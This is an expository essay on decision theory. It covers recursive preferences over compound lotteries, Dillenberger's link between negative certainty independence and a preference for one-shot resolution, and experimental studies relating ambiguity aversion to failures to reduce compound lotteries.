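If the toss comes first, the recursive couple judges each result by itself before averaging, so it values the shared fate at 0.5 and the opposed fates at 0. It therefore cares about fair outcomes in risks that resolve early and about fair chances in risks that resolve last. It is hard to think of a moral reason for this division.

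The division can also leave both partners worse off. Suppose Chicago would give each of them a utility of 0.4, and the couple can still choose Chicago after seeing the coin. At the start, a naive couple values the toss at 0.5 and Chicago at 0.4, so it chooses the toss. Once it sees the result, it values that result at only 0.3, so it moves to Chicago. Each partner then gets 0.4, whereas following the coin would have given each an expected utility of 0.5.

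Gustafsson's *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* raises this type of objection to rules that give extra weight to people with poor expectations and then add up the results. The geometric mean is such a rule, since maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the partners' expected utilities. Folding back makes the couple consistent but does not prevent the loss. The recursive couple foresees that it would not follow the result of the toss, so it plans on Chicago from the start. Each partner then gets a utility of 0.4, although each would have an expected utility of 0.5 if they tossed the coin and followed the result.

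Some people do treat fairness stage by stage. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) asked students to help divide 20 lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, one of which would win $10. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, often unequally, and the student assigned the other ten. Most students assigned theirs so that each family had ten in total. The experimenters then revealed whether the winning ticket was one of the student's ten and, if it was, let the student reassign those ten. The most common pattern was to equalise the totals at first, and then to split the student's ten tickets evenly once the winning ticket was known to be among them.

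If the computer had given all its tickets to one family, this revision raised that family's overall chance of winning to 75%. Yet many students chose the same revision when they had to plan in advance. About 40% preferred to commit to their first division and about 30% preferred to stay flexible, but those most likely to revise tended to want flexibility. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a consistent wish to apply a simple rule of equal treatment at each decision.

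A recursive agent would behave the same way. Suppose winning gives a family a utility of 1 and losing 0, and the computer has given all its tickets to the first family. If one draw settles everything, giving the student's ten tickets to the second family is worth 0.5. But if the student will first learn which group of ten contains the winner, that division is worth 0, because learning the group reveals which family wins. Splitting the ten evenly is worth 0.25, since half the time it leaves a fair draw for the last stage. The agent would plan the revision and refuse to commit against it. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the simple rule, and a preference for commitment would be inconsistent with both.

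### Garrabrant's case against independence

Garrabrant rejects independence with a longer story about the same couple. Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which would suit Bob far better than either city and would suit Alice about as well as Boston. If they get the offer, they will go. They must decide what to do if it falls through. These invented utilities fit the story:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Value to the couple |
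|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Boston | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

If California were not a possibility, they would choose Boston. When California is likely, Bob already expects to do well, so they let Alice have Atlanta if he doesn't get the job. This change from Boston to Atlanta violates independence, unless the couple's utilities for the two cities may depend on whether Bob had a chance at the job. Garrabrant thinks the couple is being fair and sees no mistake in its reasoning. He thinks an individual with several kinds of preferences could reasonably treat them the way the couple treats Alice and Bob.

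The obvious objection is a money pump. If the job falls through, a bookmaker could offer to exchange Atlanta for Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse and carry out the policy they chose when California was still possible. He calls this being updateless. He thinks a couple that had never discussed what to do without the job should likewise follow the plan they would have made if they had thought about it earlier. The argument assumes that Bob cannot compensate Alice for moving to Boston, since both might prefer that.

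Like McClennen's resolute choice, this defence keeps reduction and gives up consequentialism. A couple with recursive preferences would not make Garrabrant's choice. They would fold back from the point where the job has fallen through, where Boston is worth 0.35 and Atlanta 0.32. They would therefore plan on Boston, however likely California was and however well Bob would have done there.

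## Why would an agent want all its uncertainty resolved at once?

An agent with time neutrality doesn't care whether the coin lands early or late, as the couple did, but it may still care how many stages there are. The recursive agent in the Allais tree values the gamble at 444 in one draw but only 381 in two. Dillenberger compares this attitude to that of a student who is anxious to hear an exam grade but would rather wait for it than receive the marks question by question.

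Dillenberger showed that recursive agents always prefer to have uncertainty resolved in a single stage exactly when their choices between ordinary one-stage lotteries show a particular kind of attraction to certainty.

### Two properties

Write ρ(Q) for the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities as the compound lottery Q.

- **One-shot resolution preference (PORU):** D(ρ(Q)) ≿ Q for every compound lottery Q. The agent always weakly prefers that a compound lottery be resolved in one stage instead of gradually.
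- **Negative certainty independence (NCI):** if p ≿ δ(x), then λp + (1 − λ)q ≿ λδ(x) + (1 − λ)q for every lottery q and every λ between 0 and 1. If a lottery is at least as good as a sure prize, it stays so when both are mixed with the same third lottery.

NCI is the independence axiom restricted to cases where one of the two options is a sure prize and the agent likes the other at least as much. In Allais's problem, anyone who picks the risky B over A, the sure 3000, must also pick D over C. Anyone who picks A may pick either C or D. NCI therefore permits the common choices, A and D, but forbids the combination of B and C. Expected-utility agents satisfy both properties, since they are indifferent to the number of stages.

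An agent who folds back replaces the gamble on a branch with a sure amount it considers equally good. It makes this comparison in isolation, where certainty is most attractive. In the Allais tree, the disappointment-averse agent values an 80% chance of 4000 at a sure 2667. If the gamble and the sure amount are each combined with a 75% chance of nothing, the amount that matches the gamble rises to 3111, because the agent is indifferent between a single draw with a 20% chance of 4000 and one with a 25% chance of 3111. Under NCI, such mixing can raise the matching amount but never lower it. Folding back uses the lower amount, 2667, so the compound lottery is worth less to the agent than the single draw.

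For this agent, the figure changes because disappointment is measured against the value of the lottery being played. When the gamble stands alone, winning nothing falls 2667 short of its value, and that shortfall counts double. In the single draw, the lottery is worth only 444, so winning nothing is a much smaller disappointment.

The third lottery can also be a good one. Suppose the agent has an even chance of getting a sure 200 or the ticket with a 50% chance of 100. If one draw settles everything, the lottery is worth exactly 100. Neither of the ticket's outcomes is better than that, so the ticket offers no elation to weigh against disappointment, and the agent judges it by its average payout of 50. On its own, the ticket is worth only 33. Folding back uses that lower value, which makes the two-stage version worth 89.

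### Why the two properties are equivalent

Dillenberger proved that if an agent's preferences are continuous, favour more money, and satisfy compound independence and time neutrality, then the agent has PORU if and only if its ranking of one-stage lotteries satisfies NCI. Suppose NCI holds, and take a compound lottery that gives ticket p with probability λ and ticket q otherwise.

1. Folding back makes the compound lottery as good as the single draw λδ(c(p)) + (1 − λ)δ(c(q)), whose prizes are the two certainty equivalents.
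2. The agent likes p exactly as much as c(p) for sure. By NCI, putting p back in the place of c(p) cannot make the draw worse, so λp + (1 − λ)δ(c(q)) is at least as good as the draw in step 1.
3. For the same reason, putting q back cannot make it worse either. The result is λp + (1 − λ)q, the one-stage lottery with the original odds.

The single stage is therefore at least as good as the two stages. If there are more tickets, the agent makes more swaps.

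For the converse, suppose NCI fails. Then some lottery p is at least as good as a sure x, but λδ(x) + (1 − λ)r is strictly better than λp + (1 − λ)r. Since c(p) is at least x, λδ(c(p)) + (1 − λ)r is also strictly better than λp + (1 − λ)r. Consider a compound lottery whose first stage yields either the unresolved lottery p, with probability λ, or a prize drawn from r. Folding back gives it the value of λδ(c(p)) + (1 − λ)r, while resolving it in one stage gives it the value of λp + (1 − λ)r. The agent strictly prefers the gradual version, so PORU fails too.

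Experimenters have collected choices between one-stage lotteries for decades, and the theorem lets an economist use them to predict choices between compound lotteries. The prediction depends on Segal's axioms, so it can fail for an agent that accepts reduction, which is indifferent to the number of stages whatever it chooses in Allais's problem.

### Information the agent can act on

Now suppose the agent receives a signal about the state of the world and then chooses an action whose payoff depends on the state. An expected-utility agent always finds perfect information at least as valuable as any other signal. In 1995, Zvi Safra and Eyal Sulganik left open whether this holds for any other agents that fold back. Dillenberger showed that under Segal's axioms with time neutrality, it holds for exactly the agents with PORU.

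PORU is necessary because in some problems the action makes no difference, so comparing signals amounts to comparing ways of resolving the same lottery. It is sufficient because any partial signal can be improved, or at least made no worse, in two steps. The first step adds the practical value of better planning by letting the agent take the best action for the true state, while the news stays as gradual as before. Each second-stage lottery becomes better or stays the same, so the compound lottery does too. The second step delivers all the news at once, which is at least as good under PORU and adds any intrinsic value of avoiding suspense.

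The theorem shows that an agent with a preference for one-shot resolution of uncertainty (PORU) values perfect information most, but not that it prefers partial information to none. Such an agent may pay to avoid a partial signal it cannot use. An agent that prefers gradual resolution instead always values having no information least.

### Which theories allow it

NCI excludes most of the well-known alternatives to expected utility because it implies that mixing a lottery with its own certainty equivalent leaves its value unchanged. Suppose p is as good as a sure x, and think of p as a mixture of p with itself. By NCI, replacing one part with x gives a mixture no better than p. Replacing the other part as well gives x for sure, which is no better than that mixture. Since x is as good as p, all three must be equally good.

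David Bell and Peter Fishburn showed in 2003 that this holds for rank-dependent agents only if they maximize expected utility, even if one checks only lotteries with two prizes. Dillenberger used their result to exclude the rest of the rank-dependent family. A geometric argument also excludes quadratic utility, in which the agent assigns a number to each pair of prizes and weights it by the product of their probabilities.

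This was unexpected because Segal had found conditions under which rank-dependent agents do prefer a single stage. Let f(p) be the weight such an agent gives to a chance p of the better of two prizes. Segal required that f be convex and that its elasticity, the percentage change in f for a 1% change in p, never fall as p rises. These conditions ensure a preference for a single stage in the two-prize, two-stage lotteries Segal considered, but Dillenberger showed that they don't ensure it with three prizes.

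The counterexample uses f(p) = p², with utility equal to money. A ticket with a 71% chance of 2 is worth 1, because the square of 0.71 is about one half. An agent who folds back therefore also values a coin toss between that ticket and a sure 1 at 1. A single draw with the same odds gives an 85.4% chance of at least 1 and a 35.4% chance of 2. Its value is 0.854² + 0.354², or about 0.85, so the agent prefers the two-stage lottery.

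An agent that makes Allais's choices can do the same. Let f(p) = p/(2 − p), which also meets Segal's condition. This rank-dependent agent values any chance of a single prize as the disappointment-averse agent does, so it chooses A and D, and it prefers one stage in the Allais tree. It values a two-in-three chance of 2 at 1, so a coin toss between that chance and a sure 1 is also worth 1 to it. But it values a single draw with the same overall odds at only 0.91, so it prefers two stages here. (The disappointment-averse agent values both at 1.) Dillenberger describes aversion to gradual resolution and proneness to Allais-type behaviour as synonymous, which is too strong, because an agent can make Allais's choices in the standard problem and still violate NCI elsewhere.

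Under betweenness, mixing a lottery with its certainty equivalent leaves its value unchanged, but this does not guarantee NCI. An agent whose preferences satisfy betweenness values a lottery as if by expected utility, using a utility function that depends on the lottery's own value. NCI then requires, roughly, that the agent be most averse to a lottery's risk under the utility function for that lottery's value. Under the function for any other value, the lottery must compare at least as well with its certainty equivalent.

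If the utility function changes smoothly with v, this requirement leads back to expected utility. At a smooth peak the slope is zero, so a tiny change in v has no effect on the agent's risk aversion there. Every v is the value of some lotteries, so this holds at every v, and the agent's risk aversion never changes with v. Dillenberger's proof assumes that the utility function is at least twice differentiable in both the prize and v, with continuous and bounded derivatives.

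Gul's theory is an exception because its utility function has a kink at v, where disappointment turns into elation. Shiri Artstein-Avidan and Dillenberger showed that the agent has PORU if the coefficient β is zero or positive, and prefers gradual resolution if β is between −1 and 0. For example, an agent with β = −0.5 gives disappointment half weight. It values an even chance of winning 1 at 0.67 if a single toss decides and at 0.74 if the best of three tosses does, so it would pay to have the uncertainty resolved gradually.

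### Caution about one's own tastes

In 2010 it was not known whether an agent could satisfy NCI without betweenness. Dillenberger and Selman Erol later constructed one. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, then characterised every agent with NCI whose preferences are complete, continuous and favour more money. Such an agent acts as if it had a set of utility functions and were unsure which to use. It works out a lottery's certainty equivalent under each function and takes the lowest:

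V(p) = inf c(p, v), over all v in the set.

A sure prize has the same certainty equivalent under every utility function, so caution never lowers its value. This is why the agent is attracted to certainty. The agent behaves like someone who can compare only some lotteries with confidence and who takes the sure prize when in doubt between it and a lottery.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce Allais's choices with just two utility functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8. The first gives the lower value for B, 2904, so the agent chooses the sure 3000 over B. The second gives the lower values for C and D, 530 and 535, so the agent chooses D over C.

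The same agent shows why NCI leads to PORU. In a single draw, it must apply one utility function to the whole lottery. When it folds back, it can choose the least favourable function afresh at each stage, which can only lower the value. In the Allais tree, it values the 80% gamble at 2904 with the first function, then values a 25% chance of 2904 at 513 with the second. It values a single draw with the same overall odds at 535. Folding back also combined different worst cases for the urn with 30 red balls.

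### Do people satisfy negative certainty independence?

Early evidence supported NCI. When John Conlisk repeated Allais's two questions in 1989, 119 of 236 subjects violated expected utility, but only 16 of them did so in the direction that NCI forbids. When Conlisk altered the lotteries so that none was a sure thing, the share of subjects violating expected utility fell from about 50% to about 32%, which suggests that certainty matters. In the survey that Echenique and Tserenjigmid analysed, the forbidden pattern was also much rarer than the usual one.

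But most of these tests had little chance of detecting a violation of NCI. The axiom restricts only people who like the risky option at least as much as the sure prize, and experimenters have usually picked amounts that lead most subjects to choose the sure prize. About a third of the surveyed designs use Kahneman and Tversky's exact parameters, under which only 20% of subjects chose the risky option.

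Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, removed this bias. They used 45 lotteries spread evenly over the possible odds of winning $10, $20 and $30. Subjects chose between $20 for sure and one of these lotteries, then chose again after the experimenters mixed both options with the same third lottery in three different proportions. Those who had preferred the $20 violated independence 15% of the time. Those who had preferred the risky lottery violated it almost 40% of the time, by switching to the safer option after mixing, which NCI rules out.

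The pattern persisted when Jain and Nielsen controlled for how strongly subjects preferred one option, so random error does not easily explain it. It also persisted when they changed the third lottery, lowered the worst prize to zero, or replaced the sure $20 with a 90% chance of $20. If these choices reflect stable preferences, they suggest a preference for compound lotteries that resolve gradually. Reversing the inequalities in Dillenberger's proof shows that a recursive agent who satisfies the opposite axiom has this preference.

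Dillenberger acknowledges that NCI also conflicts with the common ratio effect for losses. Many people would rather risk losing 4000 than accept a certain loss of 3000, but when both losses are unlikely, they prefer the chance of losing 3000. This violates NCI because they prefer a gamble to a sure outcome, then reverse that preference when both options are mixed with the same chance of losing nothing.

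The equivalence between NCI and PORU is a theorem, so this evidence doesn't affect it. But NCI describes people's choices best for gains when the sure prize is attractive, and those cases are too limited to predict a general dislike of gradual resolution. Researchers have also tested for that dislike directly by varying how often people receive news.

### The gradual resolution premium

The gradual resolution premium is what an agent would pay to have a compound lottery resolved in one stage. It equals the certainty equivalent of the one-stage version minus that of the compound lottery. For the disappointment-averse agent in the Allais tree, the premium on the plan to gamble is 444 − 381, or about 63.

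The loss from the extra stage comes on top of the ordinary risk premium, which is the amount the agent would give up to replace a one-stage lottery with its average payout. The gamble pays 800 on average, of which the agent loses 356 to risk and another 63 to the extra stage.

The two premiums need not have the same sign. If Gul's agent has a small positive β and a sufficiently convex utility function, it prefers some gambles to receiving their average payout for certain, but still wants them resolved at once. Dillenberger shows that an agent averse to every risk can violate NCI, and so prefer some lotteries to be resolved gradually, if it gives disappointment more weight when more is at stake.

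With enough stages the premium can consume nearly the whole value of a lottery. Suppose a series of fair tosses decides whether the agent wins 1 or nothing, and it wins if most of them come up heads. Its chance of winning is 50% however long the series is. The disappointment-averse agent again counts an even chance as a third of the higher amount plus two thirds of the lower, so it folds back the best of three tosses like this:

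1. With one head and one tail, the last toss is worth 1/3.
2. After a first head, the next toss brings either victory or that tie, so the position is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.
3. After a first tail, the next toss brings either the tie or defeat, so the position is worth 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
4. At the start, the series is worth 1/3 × 5/9 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 7/27, or 0.259.

| Series | Chance of winning | Value to the agent | Gradual resolution premium |
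|---|---|---|---|
| One toss | 50% | 0.333 | 0 |
| Best of three | 50% | 0.259 | 0.074 |
| Best of five | 50% | 0.210 | 0.123 |
| Best of 101 | 50% | 0.0003 | 0.333 |

Folding back gives the same values as calculating expected utility with a biased coin that lands heads a third of the time. By the law of large numbers, such a coin almost never produces a majority of heads in a long series, so the value tends to zero.

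Dillenberger's general theorem covers any agent that folds back with the same rule at every stage and values a chance α of x, and otherwise a lower prize y, by

π(α)φ(x) + (1 − π(α))φ(y).

Here φ is an increasing function of money, and π is a continuous, increasing weight that runs from 0 to 1. The theorem says that if π(α) < α for every α strictly between 0 and 1, a lottery with any number of prizes can be split into finitely many stages that keep its final odds the same and bring its value as close as one likes to that of its worst prize.

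The proof builds other lotteries from the coin series. For a 30% chance of winning, a first stage gives the agent a 60% chance of entering a series. For a 75% chance, an agent who loses one series enters a second. If there are more than two prizes, series between the best two reduce their combined value almost to that of the lower prize, and the construction then continues with the next prize.

The conditions do not include NCI. The rank-dependent agent with f(p) = p/(2 − p) sometimes prefers two stages to one, but it values every coin series in the table exactly as the disappointment-averse agent does.

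Under the theorem, some way of splitting a lottery into stages removes almost all of its value, but not every long sequence of stages does. The coin series is especially harmful because the outcome can stay in doubt for a long time. Suppose instead that the agent wins 1 only by clearing several equally difficult hurdles, with a 50% chance of clearing them all, and that failing any hurdle ends the attempt. The value is 0.30 with two hurdles and falls towards 0.25, but no lower, as the number of hurdles grows.

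Dillenberger suggests that risk aversion and PORU together could help explain why people overpay for insurance on small items, and cites a shop that insured a $90 phone for $1.70 a week. A year's cover therefore cost nearly $90, when a fair price was closer to $9. But the risk of losing a phone is like the row of hurdles, because the phone has to survive each week in turn. The disappointment-averse agent with β = 1 would never pay more than twice the fair price, or about $18, however many stages the year contained. Gul's agent with linear utility would need a β of about 9, counting disappointment ten times as heavily as elation, to accept the shop's price for a single week.

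Benartzi and Thaler's account of why investors demand such high returns on shares predicts similar behaviour for a different reason. Their investors are more sensitive to losses than to gains and judge each result by itself, so frequent news makes shares less attractive. Because it folds back, Dillenberger's agent also seems to judge each stage by itself, but it cares only about its final wealth.

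## Is ambiguity aversion a failure to reduce lotteries over probabilities?

A recursive agent that prefers one-shot resolution values a lottery less when it resolves in stages. The same preference might explain why people avoid bets with unknown odds, because one can treat such a bet as a compound lottery in which the first stage sets the odds and the second determines whether the bet wins.

### Ellsberg's two urns

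Daniel Ellsberg proposed the standard example of ambiguity aversion in 1961. A player chooses between two urns of red and black balls, names a colour, and wins a prize if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is that colour. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) used a version with ten balls in each urn. The known urn holds five of each colour, while the player doesn't know how many balls in the unknown urn are red. Many people don't care which colour they name, yet would rather bet on the known urn.

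Someone who prefers betting on red from the known urn to betting on red from the unknown one must think the unknown urn gives red less than half the time. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must think the unknown urn gives black less than half the time. The two probabilities have to add up to one, so no subjective probability fits both choices. The preference for known over unknown odds is called ambiguity aversion.

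Ambiguity aversion conflicts with probabilistic sophistication as well as with expected utility. Mark Machina and David Schmeidler called agents probabilistically sophisticated if they assign a probability to every event and then rank the resulting lotteries in any way that favours better odds. Such agents can make Allais's choices but not Ellsberg's.

Ellsberg concluded that "there are uncertainties that are not risks". In 1969 Vernon Smith suspected that people who avoid an urn of unknown composition would also avoid a compound lottery with stated odds. If so, he wrote, one should ask "are there risks that are not risks?" Halevy and Ozdenoren (2022) quote both remarks in *Uncertainty and Compound Lotteries*.

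### Folding back the unknown urn

Segal turned this suspicion into a model in 1987. The agent treats the unknown urn as a lottery over its possible compositions, gives up reduction, and folds back. Here is the calculation for the disappointment-averse agent, which values a chance p of a prize of 1 at p/(2 − p):

1. If the urn holds k red balls, a bet on red is worth k/(20 − k). This is 0 with no red balls, 0.333 with five, and 1 with ten.
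2. Suppose the agent considers all eleven compositions equally likely. The bet is then an even lottery over eleven values, six of which turn out to be elating and five disappointing.
3. The six higher values add up to 3.785 and the five lower ones to 0.590. The value v of the bet solves 3.785 − 6v = 2(5v − 0.590), which gives v = 0.310.

The known urn is worth 0.333, so the agent prefers it, even though the agent assigns red an overall probability of one half in both urns.

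An agent that prefers one-shot resolution and has symmetric beliefs about the two colours never prefers the unknown urn, because the known urn is the one-stage version of the same lottery. As Halevy and Ozdenoren note, Özgür Evren showed in 2019 that for recursive agents, ambiguity aversion corresponds to a property much like the preference for one-shot resolution and is related to negative certainty independence.

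The size of the effect depends on what the agent believes. If it thinks the urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, the first stage determines the outcome, so by time neutrality the bet is worth 0.333, the same as a bet on the known urn. Halevy illustrates Segal's model with the belief that the urn is all red with probability α, all black with probability α, and otherwise evenly split. The rank-dependent agent with f(p) = p/(2 − p) prefers the known urn to this one, and values the bet on this one at 0.295 when α is one quarter. The disappointment-averse agent values it at 0.333 whatever α is, because its preferences satisfy betweenness and the belief mixes two lotteries that the agent finds equally good.

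### Recursive expected utility

Another family of models keeps expected utility at each stage but uses two utility functions. The best known is the smooth model that Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. It values a bet f at

U(f) = Σ μ(π) φ(Σ π(s) u(f(s))).

Here π is one possible assignment of probabilities to the states s, and μ(π) is the agent's subjective probability that π is the right one. The inner sum is the bet's expected utility if π is right. If φ is linear, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes variation in expected utility across the possible π, and so is averse to ambiguity.

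Mathematically, this is Kreps and Porteus's recursion with a subjective first stage, and a concave φ corresponds to preferring late resolution.

Two further urns, each filled according to a stated lottery, illustrate the difference from Segal's model. In the uniform urn, a draw from eleven tickets numbered 0 to 10 sets the number of red balls. In the single-colour urn, a draw from two tickets makes the balls all red or all black. The recursive expected-utility agent below has a linear u and a square-root φ, and applies the formula to stated odds as well as subjective ones.

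| Urn | Disappointment-averse agent | Recursive expected-utility agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known (five red, five black) | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Uniform | 0.310 | 0.417 |
| Single-colour | 0.333 | 0.250 |

A recursive expected-utility agent values an urn less the more its possible compositions differ. A disappointment-averse agent places equal value on an urn with only one possible composition and an urn whose possible compositions differ as much as they can, and values an urn between these extremes less.

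Klibanoff and colleagues prefer to read φ as applying only when the agent has to form its own beliefs about the probabilities, not when the odds are stated. The agent would then value all three urns in the table equally and mark down only the urn with unknown odds. The usual version of the multiple-priors model makes the same prediction.

Haluk Ergin and Faruk Gul derived the same formula in a different way in a 2009 paper. They separate a bet into issues, such as which ball comes out and what the urn contains. An agent may assign the same probabilities to two issues and still prefer to bet on one of them. Halevy observes that this preference is hard to justify when both issues are lotteries with stated probabilities. In the same year, Kyoungwon Seo derived the formula for an agent who also ranks lotteries whose prizes are bets. In Seo's theory, the agent is ambiguity averse if and only if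 it violates reduction.

Halevy and Vincent Feltkamp suggested in 2005 that people may dislike spread in stated odds because real risks often come in bundles. Suppose a player bets on red and someone draws two balls from the same urn, replacing the first before drawing the second. The chance of winning both times is 25% with the known urn, 35% with the uniform urn and 50% with the single-colour urn, and with each urn losing both times is as likely as winning both. A risk-averse player should therefore prefer the known urn, then the uniform one. People who have learned to prefer less spread in such cases may go on doing so when there is only one draw.

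### Halevy's experiment

Halevy had 142 subjects price bets on all four urns. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars for 104 of them and 20 for the rest. For each urn, subjects chose a colour to bet on and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. They sold it if a random offer from a computer was higher than that price, and otherwise played it. This procedure can distort the values of people who violate reduction, but Segal's model still predicts equal prices for the known and single-colour urns.

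Halevy classified subjects as ambiguity-neutral if they priced the known and unknown urns equally, and as reducing compound lotteries if they priced the known, uniform and single-colour urns equally.

| | Reduced | Did not reduce | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-neutral | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Not ambiguity-neutral | 1 | 113 | 114 |

If attitudes to ambiguity and to compound lotteries had been unrelated in Halevy's experiment, one would expect about 18 subjects to reduce compound lotteries without being neutral to ambiguity. Only one showed this pattern, which the multiple-priors model and Klibanoff and colleagues' reading of the smooth model predict. Seventeen subjects priced every bet at exactly its average payout, and they account for much of the association. They may have calculated the odds or just picked a round number. The association remained significant when Halevy left them out.

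Nearly all the other subjects fell into two groups of equal size, judging by how they priced the three urns with stated odds:

| Prices of the urns with stated odds | Theory | $2 prize | $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Expected utility, multiple priors | 21 | 5 |
| Known and single-colour equal, uniform different | Segal's model | 41 | 17 |
| Steadily falling or rising from known to uniform to single-colour | Recursive expected utility, bundled risks | 42 | 16 |

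These groups are approximate. Three subjects in the top row had prices that differed by a cent or two. Another 47 fitted none of the patterns exactly, and Halevy assigned them to groups by the gap between their prices for the known and single-colour urns, relative to the overall spread of their prices.

Halevy did not use the price of the unknown urn to form the groups, so that price can be used to test them. In Segal's model, people who dislike the uniform urn should also dislike the unknown one. Only 3 of the 58 subjects in Segal's group set a price for the unknown urn that contradicted the model, compared with 14 of the 58 in the recursive expected-utility group. Within each group, the ambiguity premium also varied with the subject's other prices in the direction the theory predicts. But some of that correlation is automatic in Segal's group. Its members price the known and single-colour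 urns alike, so an error in that common price affects both sides of the comparison.

### Why reduction could imply neutrality

Halevy and Ozdenoren offer a theory of this link that doesn't depend on either formula. They call an agent two-stage probabilistically sophisticated if it ranks bets by converting each one into a compound lottery and ranking those lotteries. Segal's model and recursive expected utility both have this property. The multiple-priors model does not, because improving one of a bet's possible lotteries leaves the bet's value unchanged as long as the worst one stays the same.

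Their main axiom, calibration, requires that the same list of first-stage probabilities can be used for every event. For each event, the agent finds a bet on it as good as a particular compound lottery with those first-stage probabilities, whose tickets give various chances of winning. If two events cannot both happen, a bet that wins if either happens is as good to the agent as the compound lottery that adds each ticket's two chances together. A further axiom extends this from simple bets to those with several prizes.

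Now suppose the agent also satisfies reduction:

1. By calibration, a bet on red from the unknown urn is as good as some stated compound lottery.
2. By reduction, that compound lottery is as good as a single draw with the same final odds.
3. The agent therefore acts as if red had one probability, the average over the compositions it considers possible. If it has no reason to favour either colour, this is one half, so it is indifferent between the unknown urn and the known one.

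An agent that satisfies calibration and is not neutral to ambiguity must therefore violate reduction. The converse does not follow, because an agent might be neutral and still fail to reduce a compound lottery that matches none of the available bets. Seo's result holds in both directions, but only for recursive expected utility, which describes about half of Halevy's non-neutral subjects.

The theorem does not show whether people satisfy calibration, the axiom that they treat their own uncertainty about the odds exactly as they would a stated lottery over those odds.

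### Subjects who can do the arithmetic

Other researchers have since found the same association among students and in a representative sample of Americans, though it is weaker among people with mathematical training. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) gave 115 French students bets on two-ball urns with a prize of €50. Of the 17 students who reduced compound lotteries, 4 were averse to ambiguity. All 4 were among the 75 students from an elite engineering school. Of the 30 students who were ambiguity-neutral, 17 failed to reduce. About 15% of the engineers reduced, as did about 15% of the other students, and the engineers were less often ambiguity-neutral.

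The experimental method should, if anything, have made the link stronger. A participant drew the two balls for the unknown urn from a bag of twelve in front of everyone, which encourages people to think of the urn as a two-stage lottery. But the numbers are small and the criterion is strict. A subject had to name one pair of equal values to count as neutral and several to count as reducing, so careless answers could easily make neutral people appear not to reduce. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the engineers who reduced and still avoided the unknown urn.

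Abdellaoui and colleagues also found that the average premium for avoiding a compound lottery rose from €0.36 when the chance of winning was 1 in 12 to €2.23 when it was 11 in 12. Ambiguity aversion tends to grow with the chance of winning too, but aversion to ordinary one-stage risk does as well, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a common cause.

Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti found a somewhat weaker link than Halevy's among climate policymakers in 2020. They and Aydogan then studied people who price risk for a living. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* compares 84 actuaries, recruited at an international congress in Berlin, with 125 social science students in Milan. Subjects bet on the colour of a card from a deck, with stakes ten times higher for the actuaries. The table gives the average premium for avoiding each deck in favour of one with equal numbers of red and black cards, as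 a share of the value of the preferred bet.

| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, stated equal odds | −1% | 1% |
| 25% or 75% red, stated equal odds | 2% | 14% |
| All red or all black, unknown odds | 12% | 13% |
| 25% or 75% red, unknown odds | 11% | 18% |
| Composition entirely unknown | 19% | 19% |

The actuaries avoided the deck of unknown composition as strongly as the students did, but they had almost no aversion to compound lotteries with stated odds. The correlation between the premium for the stated 25%-or-75% deck and the premium for the unknown deck was 0.48 among students and 0.11 among actuaries, and the actuaries' correlation was not significantly different from zero.

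Fifteen of the 35 actuaries who were not ambiguity-neutral reduced both compound lotteries, as did 19 of the 96 non-neutral students. In Halevy's experiment, only 1 of 114 non-neutral subjects reduced compound lotteries. The definitions may explain some of this gap, since Aydogan and colleagues counted subjects as neutral only if they were indifferent to all three decks with unknown odds, and an error on any of them would make a neutral subject look non-neutral. The averages in the table do not depend on that definition. The actuaries were also about twenty years older than the students and had more education and experience, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mathematical skill.

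### Teaching people to reduce

Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, manipulated people's ability to reduce compound lotteries. They excluded students of mathematical subjects and randomly divided 130 others into two groups. One group learned how to multiply out a compound lottery, and the other learned three rules of Dutch grammar. Afterward, 74% of the first group could solve a difficult compound lottery, compared with 28% of the second.

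The experimenters tested three hypotheses. The first is that people see unknown odds as a compound lottery and simply dislike such lotteries, in which case the lesson should change nothing. The second is that people see unknown odds this way but dislike compound lotteries because they can't calculate the odds, in which case the lesson should reduce both aversions. The third is that people who can't calculate the odds of a compound lottery experience those odds as unknown, and dislike the lottery for that reason. In that case the lesson should reduce only the aversion to compound lotteries, and the correlation between the two aversions should disappear.

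Wu and colleagues measured ambiguity aversion by finding the stated chance of winning that each subject considered as good as a bet on an event. They did the same for the opposite event, then subtracted the sum of the two chances from 100%. Someone who would exchange either bet for a 40% chance of winning scores 20%, and a neutral person scores zero. Some bets used envelopes of coloured stones. Others were on the price of a Hong Kong share, so the uncertainty did not come from an experimenter.

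| Average aversion to | Dutch lesson | Probability lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Compound lottery, equally likely compositions | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Compound lottery, unequal odds | 13.9% | 4.3% |
| Envelope of unknown composition | 22.2% | 17.8% |
| Share price | 26.2% | 21.4% |

Aversion to compound lotteries nearly vanished, while aversion to unknown odds fell by a statistically insignificant amount. The correlation between aversion to the unknown envelope and aversion to the lottery with equally likely compositions was 0.64 in the Dutch group and −0.01 in the probability group. These results match the hypothesis that compound lotteries seem ambiguous to people who can't work them out.

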